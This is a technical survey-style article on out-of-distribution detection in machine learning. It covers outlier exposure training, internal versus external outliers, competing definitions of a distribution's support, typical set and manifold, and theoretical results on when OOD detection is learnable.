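# Internal and external outliers in out-of-distribution detection

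## How outliers are used to train an out-of-distribution detector

A classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes, even inputs of a kind that never appeared in its training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a small image network to tell cars from trucks and then gave it pictures of dogs. The network labelled dogs as trucks, with nearly the same confidence as for real trucks. Training had worked in the ordinary sense, but it only required the network to learn features that separate cars from trucks, and some of those features may also fit a dog.

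Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of flagging inputs that come from a different distribution than the model's training data, which is called in-distribution (ID) data. One way to build a detector is to train it on examples of what it should flag. The OOD inputs that the detector will receive in use aren't available during training, so researchers use stand-ins, which they either build from the ID data (internal outliers) or take from other datasets (external outliers).

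### Scores and how to grade them

A detector usually computes an outlier score for each input, which should rise as the input gets less familiar, and flags the input when the score reaches a threshold. With a classifier, the easiest score to compute is the negative of the top class's probability. An image with a top-class probability of 0.97 scores −0.97, and one with 0.30 scores −0.30. A threshold of −0.5 accepts the first and flags the second. Some papers use a familiarity score instead and reverse the inequality, which gives the same result.

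AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher outlier score than a random ID input, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(S(x_{\text{out}}) > S(x_{\text{in}})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(S(x_{\text{out}}) = S(x_{\text{in}})\big)$$

Suppose three ID images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two OOD images score 0.5 and 0.9. Of the six pairs of one ID and one OOD image, the OOD image has the higher score in five, so the AUROC is 83%. Scoring at chance would give 50%. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke et al., 2022) proves that two scores have the same AUROC for every choice of distributions exactly when one is a strictly increasing function of the other.

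FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. Li and colleagues measured it for 14 image models, with ImageNet-1K (photographs in 1,000 classes) as the ID data and three other datasets as OOD data. With the top-class probability as the score, FPR95 averaged 66.5%, so about two thirds of the OOD images were accepted as ID.

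FPR95 has a second meaning. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats outliers as the positive class, so its FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as outliers when the detector catches 95% of the outliers. AUROC is the same under either convention, but FPR95 generally differs, so its values should only be compared between papers that use the same convention.

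### What counts as a different distribution

Semantic shift is a change in what the input is, such as when a classifier of cars and trucks receives an image of a dog. Covariate shift is a change in how a known class looks, so the input distribution $p(x)$ changes but the labelling rule $p(y \mid x)$ does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that trains on daytime images and then has to work at night.

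Whether a detector should flag covariate shift depends on its purpose. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark covering about 40 detection methods, counts a blurry photograph of a dog as ID because a dog classifier should still recognise it. *COOkeD* (2025), which describes a detector made of several classifiers, also treats covariate-shifted images as ID. Someone who wants to know when a camera has gone out of focus would want the detector to flag the blurry photograph.

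Test outliers also differ in how closely they resemble the ID data. Those that resemble it closely are called near-OOD, and the rest are called far-OOD. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as bird and truck, apples and bottles from its sister dataset CIFAR-100 are near-OOD, and handwritten digits are far-OOD. Near-OOD inputs can be the dangerous ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues mention a diagnosis system that confidently labels a disease absent from its training data as a known one.

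The boundary between near-OOD and far-OOD data is not settled. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, defined near-OOD datasets as differing from the ID data only semantically, and far-OOD datasets as also having an obvious covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues group the test sets for CIFAR by content, but they judged ImageNet's thousand classes too varied for that and group its test sets by how well detectors perform on them. Near-OOD detection on ImageNet is therefore harder partly by definition. With the top-class probability as the score, one standard ImageNet network reaches an AUROC of 76% on near-OOD images and 85% on far-OOD images. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) also applies "near" and "far" to covariate shift, according to how much the input statistics change.

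### The outlier exposure objective

Outlier exposure (OE) means training a model on ID data together with example outliers, and teaching it to treat the outliers as unfamiliar. For a classifier with $K$ classes, Hendrycks and colleagues minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{ID}}\big(-\log f_y(x)\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{outliers}}\Big(-\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log f_k(x')\Big)$$

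where $f_k(x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $k$. The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution, which gives $1/K$ to every class, and the prediction on an outlier. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 in their image experiments and 1.0 in their text experiments.

With four classes, an outlier that gets the prediction (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) has a loss of $-(\ln 0.97 + 3\ln 0.01)/4 \approx 3.46$. A uniform prediction has the lowest possible loss, $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. A prediction of (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) reduces the loss to 1.82 even though the top class still dominates, because most of the original loss comes from the three tiny probabilities. The gradient of the outlier term with respect to the logit of class $k$ (the raw number that the network turns into a probability) is $f_k - 1/K$. For the confident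 prediction, that is 0.72 for the first class and −0.24 for each of the others. A training step therefore lowers the first logit and raises the other three, and the gradient reaches zero when the prediction is uniform.

Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned trained classifiers with this objective, for ten epochs (passes through the data) in most of the image experiments. For CIFAR-10, the average AUROC over a range of test outliers rose from 89.3% to 97.8%. This result is meaningful only because the training and test outliers came from separate datasets. Zhang and colleagues report that in the first OpenOOD benchmark, some outlier classes appeared in both training and testing, which turned detection into ordinary supervised classification. For the CIFAR benchmarks, they assembled a replacement set of training outliers from 597 ImageNet classes, none of which occurs among the test outliers.

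Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what a perfectly trained OE classifier would compute. Write $q(x)$ for the probability that $x$ came from the ID data and not from the training outliers, and $p(y \mid x, \text{ID})$ for the correct class probabilities if it did come from the ID data. The classifier's output is then

$$f_y(x) = q(x)\,p(y \mid x, \text{ID}) + \frac{1-q(x)}{K}$$

As $q$ falls, the output moves from the class prediction towards the uniform one. With four classes, an input whose top probability would be 0.97 if it were certainly ID gets 0.61 when $q$ is one half. An ID image that could belong to two classes also gets a low top probability, even when $q$ is 1, so the detector can wrongly classify it as out-of-distribution.

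$q$ compares the ID data only with the training outliers. Where neither has any samples, $q$ is undefined, and the network's behaviour depends on how it extrapolates. Two sets of outliers can therefore produce quite different detectors under the same loss.

OE can also make a classifier less accurate under covariate shift. Li and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, one with OE and one without. OE improved detection on most of the semantic-shift test sets, but it cut classification accuracy by more than 10% on covariate-shifted images of the known classes. They attribute the drop to the OE objective, which trains the network to be unsure about a large and varied set of images.

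### An unknown class, and training without labels

One can also train the classifier with an extra class, "unknown", as output $K+1$ and label every training outlier with it, instead of flattening the prediction on outliers. The outlier term becomes the ordinary loss $-\log f_{K+1}(x')$, and the probability of the extra class serves as the outlier score. Under ideal training this score equals $1 - q(x)$, so ambiguity between known classes no longer affects it. The classifier can also flag outliers without a threshold, by flagging an input whenever "unknown" is its top class.

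The evidence is mixed on whether a reject class or a flattened prediction works better. Hendrycks and colleagues found classifiers with a reject class less competitive. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared several losses, including those for both methods, under the same training and found that they performed similarly. The second comparison seems the better guide because it was designed to isolate the effect of the loss.

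Both versions still depend on the training outliers. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown class. It recognised bottles and cans as unknown but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer in meaning to the known classes. A flattened prediction relies on the same $q$, so it probably has the same problem.

Many datasets have no class labels at all, which leaves no class prediction to flatten. Training then acts on the outlier score directly, pushing it down on ID data and up on outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues did this with a model that estimates how probable an image is. The outlier score is the negative log-likelihood, $\text{NLL}$, and for an ID image $x$ and an outlier $x'$ the added loss is

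$$\max\big(0,\; m + \text{NLL}(x) - \text{NLL}(x')\big)$$

which is zero once the outlier scores at least a margin $m$ above the ID image. They set $m$ to the number of pixels. Before this step the model, which had trained on CIFAR-10, tended to rate photographs of house numbers as more probable than CIFAR-10 images. Its AUROC on that pair was 15.8%, far worse than guessing. Afterwards it was 75.8%.

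*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026), which describes a detector for text, computes a squared distance $d^2$ between an input and the ID data and treats $e^{-d^2}$ as the probability that the input is ID. Before weighting, the loss for an outlier is $-\log(1 - e^{-d^2})$, which falls from about 2.35 at a squared distance of 0.1 to about 0.05 at a squared distance of 3. Training to reduce this loss therefore pushes outliers away from the ID data.

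### Internal and external outliers

All these losses work with outliers from any source. An internal outlier is a training outlier built from ID data, usually so that it falls between or just beside the clusters in that data. An external outlier comes from a different dataset.

Hendrycks and colleagues gave their CIFAR classifiers external outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of pictures from the web. Li and Zhang (2025), in *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, make internal outliers by sampling new points, starting from the midpoint between two neighbouring ID classes. These points are feature vectors, the lists of numbers by which the network represents an image, and no picture corresponds to them.

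The text example comes from intent detection, which sorts requests to a dialogue system by what the user wants. In *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021) make internal outliers by blending the feature vectors of two requests with different intents. Their external outliers are sentences from question-answering and review datasets. In the molecular example, each molecule is a graph whose nodes are atoms and whose edges are bonds. In *HGOE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) make internal outliers by blending the connection patterns of two groups of ID graphs and sampling new graphs from the blend. Their external outliers are graphs from other molecular datasets.

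The paired terms "external" and "internal" come from He and colleagues, but Zhan and colleagues had combined the two kinds of outliers three years earlier under the names "open-domain" and "synthetic".

The terms "internal" and "external" describe an outlier's source, which doesn't determine how close it is to the ID data. Zhan and colleagues assumed that their blends would be "hard" outliers, close to the ID data, and that sentences from elsewhere would be "easy" ones, far from it. That is reasonable, but a blend of two requests could fall among the requests of a third intent. External data can also overlap with ID data. CIFAR-10 is a subset of 80 Million Tiny Images, so Hendrycks and colleagues had to remove the CIFAR images from the larger collection before using it. Otherwise, some of their external outliers would have been ID images.

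## What it means for an outlier to lie inside or outside the training distribution

Whether an outlier lies inside or close to the ID data depends on how the region occupied by the data is defined. Researchers use at least four definitions: the support, the region above a density threshold, the typical set and the data manifold. The same point can lie inside the region under one definition and outside it under another.

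Suppose the ID data are single numbers drawn equally often from two Gaussian clusters, centred at −4 and +4, each with variance 1. Three test points show the disagreements. The point 4 is the centre of one cluster, 0 is midway between the clusters, and 12 is far beyond both.

| Test point | Density $p(x)$ | $-\ln p(x)$ | Distance from the overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00013 | 8.9 | 0 |
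| 4 | 0.20 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 12 | 0.0000000000000025 | 33.6 | 12 |

### Support and density

The support of a distribution is the region in which it can produce samples; formally, it is the smallest closed set with probability one. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the set of points with positive density, which for ordinary densities differs from the formal definition only at the edges. The paper defines an outlier as any point outside this set, so the ID distribution could never have produced it.

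A Gaussian density gets very small but never reaches zero, so the support of the two-cluster distribution is the whole line. By this definition, no point is an outlier, including 12 and a million.

With real data, it is hard to know whether a density is zero or just tiny. *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling* (2026) requires test inputs to lie where the training density is zero, and treats the support of a finite dataset as the range that its points cover. It doesn't specify how to fill in the space between the points, so it is unclear whether the gap at 0 counts as covered. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) raise a related problem in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. Adding the slightest Gaussian noise to either CIFAR-10 images or photographs of house numbers makes that dataset's density positive for every possible image, so the two supports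 overlap even if they were disjoint before.

A density threshold classifies a point as an outlier if $p(x) \le \lambda$, without determining whether the point lies inside or outside the training distribution. The threshold is usually set so that a fixed share of the ID data, such as 95%, has a density above $\lambda$. In the example, this gives $\lambda \approx 0.029$ and two separate accepted intervals, from about −5.96 to −2.04 and from 2.04 to 5.96, so 4 is accepted and both 0 and 12 are outliers.

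The points 0 and 12 fall on the same side of the threshold, although the density at 0 is about 50 billion times higher. Roughly one ID sample in 740 falls between −1 and 1, so a large dataset will contain a few. Fewer than one in a trillion falls between 11 and 13.

Some practical tests for "inside the support" measure distance from a single mean instead of density, so they can't detect a gap in the middle of the data. *AnyGoal* (2026), a study of models that predict how an environment changes, uses both kinds of test to check whether a set of new points stays within the support of a reference set. One check uses the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the mean relative to the spread of the data. Another estimates the density and sets the threshold at the lowest 1% of reference values. In the two-cluster example, the overall mean is 0, so a batch of points near 0 would pass the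 distance check with the best possible score but fail the density check.

### The typical set

In high dimensions, the point of highest density can be one that samples almost never fall near. A standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions is densest at the centre, but its samples lie about $\sqrt{1000} \approx 31.6$ away, and about 95% of them are between 30.2 and 33.0 away. The density falls with distance $r$ as $e^{-r^2/2}$, while the amount of space at that distance grows as $r^{999}$, so their product peaks near 31.6. The density at the centre is about $10^{217}$ times higher than at an ordinary sample, but there is almost no space near the centre for samples to fall into.

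Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, illustrate this with a Gaussian over images whose centre is a plain grey picture. Grey is the densest image, but no sample ever looks like it. They propose to test for membership of the typical set instead of for high density. A batch of $n$ inputs is typical if its average negative log density is close to the distribution's entropy $H$, which is the expected value of $-\ln p(x)$:

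$$\left|\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\ln p(x_i) \;-\; H\,\right| \le \epsilon$$

For one input and the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, the left side simplifies to $\tfrac12\,\big|\,1000 - \lVert x\rVert^2\big|$. This value is below 44 for about 95% of samples but exactly 500 at the centre, so the centre counts as an outlier. A density threshold that accepts 95% of samples would accept the centre, along with every other point within 32.8 of it.

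In the two-cluster example, the entropy is about 2.1. A tolerance of $\epsilon = 1.42$ accepts 95% of the ID data, and the typical set is the same pair of intervals as before. But if the tolerance is below 0.5, even the cluster centre at 4 is an outlier, because its density is too high.

Nalisnick and colleagues offered typicality as an explanation for the failure described earlier, where a model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns higher probability to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. But their test can't flag inputs from another distribution whose typical set lies inside the model's own. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) constructs such a case for a 1,000-dimensional Gaussian. Each outlier repeats the two coordinates of a point on a circle of radius $\sqrt2$ 500 times. It lies $\sqrt{1000} \approx 31.6$ from the Gaussian's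 centre, the typical distance for a sample, so it passes the test even though no ordinary sample has this repeating pattern.

Wang and colleagues also tried a version of the typicality test on single images, flagging any image whose likelihood was unusually high or unusually low. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and one of their generative models, this raised AUROC on house numbers from 16% to 69% compared with flagging low likelihood only, but lowered it on photographs of celebrities from 88% to 77%. Typicality seems to be a partial fix at best, and they point out that single samples from a general distribution are not guaranteed to concentrate in a typical set.

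Both the single-input and the batch version remain in use. *SCOPED* (2025) tests whether single inputs fall outside the typical set, using a threshold calibrated on ID data. *Score-based Outlier Generation via Controlling the Radon-Nikodym Derivative* (2026) defines outliers by how a whole set's log-likelihoods are distributed. The outliers it generates for CIFAR-10 have lower likelihoods than the real images but still look like them, so a low likelihood doesn't necessarily mean unfamiliar content.

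### The data manifold and two types of outlier

Most combinations of pixel values look like noise. According to the manifold hypothesis, real images concentrate near a surface, called the data manifold, that has far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. An outlier can then be off the manifold, or on it but away from the data.

If the two clusters instead lie on a horizontal line in a plane, every ID point has a vertical coordinate of zero, and the support is now the line. The point (4, 0.5) is close to the centre of a cluster but outside the support, because it is off the line. The point (6, 0) is on the line, at the edge of a cluster.

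Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, call these Type I and Type II outliers. Type I outliers are close to the data but off the manifold, like the point (4, 0.5). Type II outliers are on the manifold near the boundary of the in-distribution data, like (6, 0). For handwritten digits of 784 pixels, they modelled the manifold with 8 dimensions, so an image can leave it in 776 perpendicular directions. The Type I outliers they generated mostly change background pixels, while the Type II outliers change the digit itself.

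Type II outliers lie on a surface that encloses 95% of the training data, so about 5% of the data lies further out. These outliers are near the low-density edge of the data but still within its support. When set to accept 95% of real digits, a classifier trained on both types as an "unknown" class accepted 1.6% of handwritten letters as digits. A classifier trained on outliers from an adversarially trained image generator accepted 31.0%. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two types.

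The manifold definition is ambiguous for points in gaps between classes. In the example, (0, 0) is on the manifold if the manifold is the whole line. But Vernekar and colleagues also assume that each class has its own manifold, with low-density regions in between, which puts (0, 0) off the manifold. Noise is also a problem for the definition. *Temporal Alignment Guidance* (2025) deals with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Because the noise makes the density positive everywhere, the paper redefines the manifold as the set of points above a density threshold, which is the same as the earlier definition.

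Density alone can't distinguish internal from external outliers. Sun and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Empirical Support*, note that a point with few ID neighbours may be near an informative class boundary, or it may have drifted off the manifold or towards another class. They therefore require each generated outlier to have little ID data nearby and stay similar to its original class.

### What survives a change of coordinates

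The same data can come in different units or formats, and that choice shouldn't determine whether an input is an outlier. Le Lan and Dinh propose the principle that, with unlimited data, the result of anomaly detection should be the same under any continuous, invertible change of coordinates.

The support satisfies this principle. A point belongs to the support exactly when every neighbourhood around it has positive probability. If the change of coordinates and its inverse are both continuous, neighbourhoods map to neighbourhoods. The same samples fall into them as before, so their probabilities don't change.

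Density is different because it is probability per unit of volume, and a change of coordinates can stretch some regions more than others. In one dimension, if $y = f(x)$, then

$$p_Y(y) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

Suppose the ID data are spread evenly over two intervals, from −5 to −3 and from 3 to 5, with density 0.25 throughout. If we cube every number, the support becomes −125 to −27 and 27 to 125, and 0 is outside it both before and after. But the density is now $0.25/27 \approx 0.0093$ near 27 and $0.25/75 \approx 0.0033$ near 125. All the ID data were above a density threshold of 0.005 before the change, but afterwards the points whose original values were beyond ±4.08 fall below it. In general, a new threshold can't restore the original result, because points that had equal density no longer do.

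Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, point out that linear changes of coordinates keep the ranking by density because they stretch every region equally. By contrast, replacing each number with the share of ID data below it turns the two Gaussian clusters into a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The gap point 0 becomes 0.5, the cluster centre 4 becomes 0.75, and both have density 1. Le Lan and Dinh show that typicality fails here too, because every point has the same log density and so matches the entropy exactly. They also prove that, in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

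Kasieczka and colleagues, physicists looking for unknown particles, used simulated data to test how a change of coordinates affects detection. The background was a two-dimensional Gaussian centred at 0 in each coordinate, and the signal was the same Gaussian shifted by 1. Two detectors that learn the density of the background, directly or indirectly, found the signal reasonably well in the original coordinates but failed in coordinates that made the background uniform. A classifier trained to distinguish pure background from a mixture with 10% signal did equally well in both coordinate systems.

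The classifier succeeds because it estimates a ratio of two densities. A change of coordinates divides both by the same factor, which cancels. The quantity $q(x)$ that an ideal outlier exposure classifier learns is based on such a ratio. If ID samples and training outliers carry equal weight,

$$q(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ID}}(x)}{p_{\text{ID}}(x) + p_{\text{outlier}}(x)}$$

A density threshold can be read as the special case in which outliers are spread evenly over the chosen coordinates, an interpretation Le Lan and Dinh take from earlier work. Training on outliers replaces this hidden assumption with an explicit one about where outliers are likely to be. The explicit assumption can still be wrong, but it doesn't depend on how the data is represented.

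All of this requires an invertible change, and a classifier's features are generally not invertible. The car-and-truck network may give dogs the same features as trucks, so an input outside the support in pixel space may be inside it in feature space. Vernekar and colleagues object to detection in feature space partly because the ID distribution is defined over pixels. Many internal outliers exist only as feature vectors, so saying that one lies "between two clusters" describes one network's features and may not hold for images.

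### Inliers

In machine learning, "inlier" usually means an ordinary ID input, but survey statisticians use the word for almost the opposite. *Problems with Inliers* (Winkler, 1998) defines an inlier as an incorrect value in the interior of a distribution. Winkler's example is a temperature in the wrong units. A winter reading of 30 °F entered as 30 °C looks like a normal summer temperature.

Such errors can seriously distort an analysis. In one of Winkler's illustrations, adding smaller companies with erroneous records to a regression on companies with accurate records raises the slope from 1.0 to 1.3. His usual remedy is to add information, such as the previous year's values, until the inlier becomes an outlier. The 30 °C reading, for example, stands out only once the month is known.

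Ayhan and Greenacre, in *Identifying Inliers* (2015), drop the requirement that an inlier be a wrong value and define it as an unusual value in a central position. They say such values generally don't distort an analysis. Inliers are practically impossible to find with only one variable, but with several, one can look for values that are more central than the other variables would predict. In a table of economic indicators for 27 EU countries, they found some for Estonia and Luxembourg.

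An inlier in this sense is harder to detect than an outlier in a gap. The point 0 in the two-cluster example has data on both sides, but the density there is low, so a density threshold can flag it. A wrong value of 4 has the same density as a correct value of 4, so no score computed from that number alone can distinguish them. Formal impossibility results for overlapping distributions extend this point.

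### Source and location

An outlier's source doesn't determine its location under any of these definitions. For example, averaging the ID values −4 and 4 gives 0, which is in the gap, while averaging 3 and 5 gives 4, which is in the densest part of a cluster. Both results come from averaging ID values, but only the first is an outlier by density.

Most methods for making internal outliers try to place them in gaps in the ID data or at the low-density edges of clusters. A point in a gap is surrounded by ID data without being part of it. The point is outside the support if the data never fall in the gap, as with the two separate intervals above, but if the clusters have Gaussian tails, it is inside the strict support and below any reasonable density threshold. "Internal" is a natural word for such a point, which may be why He and colleagues use it both for outliers built from ID graphs and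 for outliers that lie among those graphs.

They expect outliers there because molecules with similar graphs can have different properties. For example, replacing one of benzene's hydrogen atoms with a hydroxyl group produces phenol, which has nearly the same graph but is solid at room temperature, while benzene is liquid. They argue that a single class of graphs can therefore split into subgroups with OOD graphs in between, whereas image classes tend to be more compact.

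Gaps can also appear because the training set is incomplete. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) describes training sets with "holes" in feature space, such as the dog breeds missing from a set of cat and dog photographs, and counts those breeds as OOD. A definition based on content would count them as ID because they are still dogs. A method that fills such a hole with training outliers could make the classifier worse at recognising dogs.

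External outliers can also lie inside the training distribution. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of several datasets used as OOD test data for ImageNet-1K. Excluding unclear cases, 59.5% of the images from Places and 57.0% of those from Species showed an object from one of ImageNet's thousand classes, but the figure was only 2.5% for a set of plant photographs. Sometimes the categories overlapped, as with "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases the object was there by chance, such as a plane in a picture of the sky.

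Bitterwolf and colleagues define an image as OOD if it contains no ImageNet object. Their percentages don't show that ImageNet's distribution could have produced these images, since a photograph with a small plane in the background may still be unlike anything in ImageNet. But content is what matters for a detector that is supposed to flag unknown classes. In Species, more than 85% of the images that one strong detector seemed to accept wrongly did contain an ImageNet object.

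Training outliers collected in the same way as these test sets carry the same risk. *Taylor Outlier Exposure* (2024) models a collected outlier set as a mixture of truly OOD data, with share $\pi$, and ID data, with share $1-\pi$. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses a benchmark that deliberately mixes ID images into the outlier set, so that methods have to separate them from the OOD images.

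The effect on outlier exposure follows from the formula for $q$. At a point where only ID data occurs, the density of the contaminated outlier set is $(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{ID}}(x)$, so

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-\pi)} = \frac{1}{2-\pi}$$

The classifier's confidence on ID inputs, which it should recognise, is 1 when the outlier set is clean. It drops to 0.91 if a tenth of the outliers are really ID data, and to 0.67 if half of them are.

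## When an outlier among the training data can be detected at all

If the same input can come from either the ID or the OOD distribution, a detector has to give the same answer in both cases, so it will sometimes be wrong no matter how it is trained. A detector can in principle catch outliers in a gap region, because little or no ID data falls near them, but some common detectors rate them as the most normal inputs.

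### How much overlap costs

Suppose ID inputs are numbers from a Gaussian centred at 0 with variance 1, OOD inputs come from the same Gaussian shifted to 1, and the two are equally common. The best detector flags an input wherever the OOD density exceeds the ID density, which here means every number above 0.5. It wrongly flags 31% of the ID inputs and wrongly accepts 31% of the OOD inputs. For equally common ID and OOD inputs, the lowest possible error rate is

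$$\frac12\int \min\big(p_{\text{ID}}(x),\,p_{\text{OOD}}(x)\big)\,dx$$

because at each point the detector can be right about only one of the two distributions, and it does best to be wrong about the less likely one.

The best possible AUROC is the probability that a random OOD number is larger than a random ID number. The OOD number minus the ID number is Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 2, so this probability is about 76%. If the OOD Gaussian is centred at 4 instead, the distributions barely overlap.

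| Centre of OOD inputs | Lowest error | Best AUROC | Best FPR95 | AUROC using ID density only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 76% | 74% | 64% |
| 4 | 2% | 99.8% | 0.9% | 99.5% |

Both Gaussians have the whole line as their support, so their supports overlap completely in both rows. The error rate depends on how much probability the distributions share.

The last column is for a detector that uses the ID density but has no information about where the OOD inputs are. Since they could fall on either side of 0, it ranks inputs by their distance from 0. This lowers AUROC by 12 percentage points for the closer Gaussian, and training on outliers could recover at most those 12 points.

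### Impossibility results for training on ID data alone

The 31% limit applies even to a detector that knows both distributions exactly. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask whether an algorithm trained only on ID data can get close to the best possible detector, given enough data.

Let $\alpha$ be the share of OOD inputs at test time. With one ID class, the risk of a detector $h$ is $R^\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha R^{\text{out}}(h)$, which combines its error rates on ID and OOD inputs. Detection is learnable for a family of ID–OOD pairs if some algorithm $A$, trained on a sample $S$ of $n$ ID inputs, satisfies

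$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R^\alpha(A(S)) - \inf_h R^\alpha(h)\Big] \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n)\to 0$$

for every pair in the family and every $\alpha$. The infimum is over the detectors that the algorithm can choose from, and the same bound $\epsilon(n)$ has to cover every case.

When the ID and OOD distributions overlap, an algorithm that sees only ID data cannot always choose the best threshold. In the example with centres 0 and 1, the best threshold is $\tfrac12 + \ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of inputs that are OOD. It is 2.7 when $\alpha = 0.1$ and −1.7 when $\alpha = 0.9$. The ID data contains no information about $\alpha$, so the algorithm has to use the same threshold in both cases.

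Fang and colleagues turn this into a necessary condition for learnability:

$$\inf_h R^\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

The right side is zero in the example, because accepting everything makes no errors on ID inputs and rejecting everything makes none on OOD inputs. But the left side is 0.31 at $\alpha = \tfrac12$. They conclude that detection isn't learnable for the family of all ID–OOD pairs if the algorithm has at least two different accept-or-reject rules to choose from.

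A similar theorem covers AUROC, which doesn't depend on $\alpha$. The obstacle is that different OOD distributions require different rankings. For example, larger numbers should get higher outlier scores if the OOD inputs are centred at 1, but lower scores if they are centred at −1.

One might hope that detection becomes learnable once the supports are disjoint. Fang and colleagues prove that it doesn't, for the family of all disjoint pairs, under three conditions:

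- The detectors have finite VC dimension, a measure of how complex their accept-or-reject rules can be.
- For every input, at least one detector rejects it.
- There is no fixed limit on how many inputs a detector can accept.

Ordinary neural networks generally meet the first condition. For suitably large fully connected networks, detection is learnable over all disjoint pairs exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible colour images the size of CIFAR's is finite, but it is about $10^{7398}$, so the guarantee probably means little for training sets of realistic size.

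*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) removed the limit on complexity and let the required number of samples vary between ID–OOD pairs. Disjoint supports were still not enough to make detection learnable. Suppose a million ID values are scattered at random between 0 and 1, with a million different OOD values among them. After a thousand ID samples, nearly every new ID input is a number the detector hasn't seen, and so is every OOD input. More samples would eventually help in this case, but for any sample size there are pairs that need a larger one, and the algorithm can't tell which pair it has.

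Garov and Chaudhuri show that no algorithm can guarantee an expected error rate below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ for every disjoint pair. If a tenth of the inputs are OOD, the guarantee can't be better than 9%, while a detector that accepts everything has an error rate of 10%.

### Conditions that make detection learnable

The same paper also has positive results. All of them assume that the supports are disjoint and that training uses no outliers.

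| Extra condition | Learnable if sample size can vary by pair | Learnable with one sample size for all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Supports more than a known distance apart | Yes | Yes, if the ID support has a known maximum width |
| ID or OOD density is smooth, to a known degree | Yes | Yes, if the ID support has a known maximum width |
| ID support is convex (two or more dimensions) | No | No |
| ID support is convex and the ID distribution has a density | Yes | No |

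If the ID and OOD supports are more than a distance $\tau$ apart, the detector can accept every input within $\tau$ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an OOD input, and with more data it covers more of the ID distribution. In the earlier example, the ID data is spread evenly from −5 to −3 and from 3 to 5. With $\tau = 1$, the detector accepts nothing between −2 and 2, so it rejects 0. But the method needs a lot of data in high dimensions. Covering a ten-dimensional cube of side 1 takes more than 400,000 balls of radius 0.25.

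The smoothness condition is Hölder continuity, $|p(x)-p(y)| \le C\lVert x-y\rVert^{\gamma}$, with $C$ and $\gamma$ known in advance. A smooth OOD density that must be zero throughout the ID support can't rise quickly just outside it, so small balls around the training examples contain few OOD inputs. If the ID density is smooth instead, the algorithm estimates it and accepts regions where the estimate is high enough. Garov and Chaudhuri remark that most standard distributions, including the Gaussian, are smooth in this sense. However, the theorem doesn't apply to Gaussian ID data, because a Gaussian's support is the whole space and no OOD distribution can have a support disjoint from it.

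A convex set contains the line segment between any two of its points. If the ID support is convex, the detector can therefore accept the convex hull of the training examples, which is the smallest convex set that contains them. This can fail when most of the data lies on the boundary of the support. For example, if nearly all of the data is on a circle and the rest is inside it, the hull of any finite sample misses almost every new point on the circle. Requiring the ID distribution to have a density solves the problem, because the boundary then has probability zero.

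Convexity also rules out gap regions. If −4 and 4 are both in a convex support, so is 0, and an OOD input at 0 would violate the assumption of disjoint supports. When the ID data has two clusters, the convex hull detector accepts every input in the gap between them, and more training data doesn't help. The result for convex supports therefore doesn't guarantee detection of the outliers that internal methods usually try to imitate. Using a separate hull for each class would let the detector reject inputs in the gaps between classes, but not in gaps inside a class, which He and colleagues expect in graph data.

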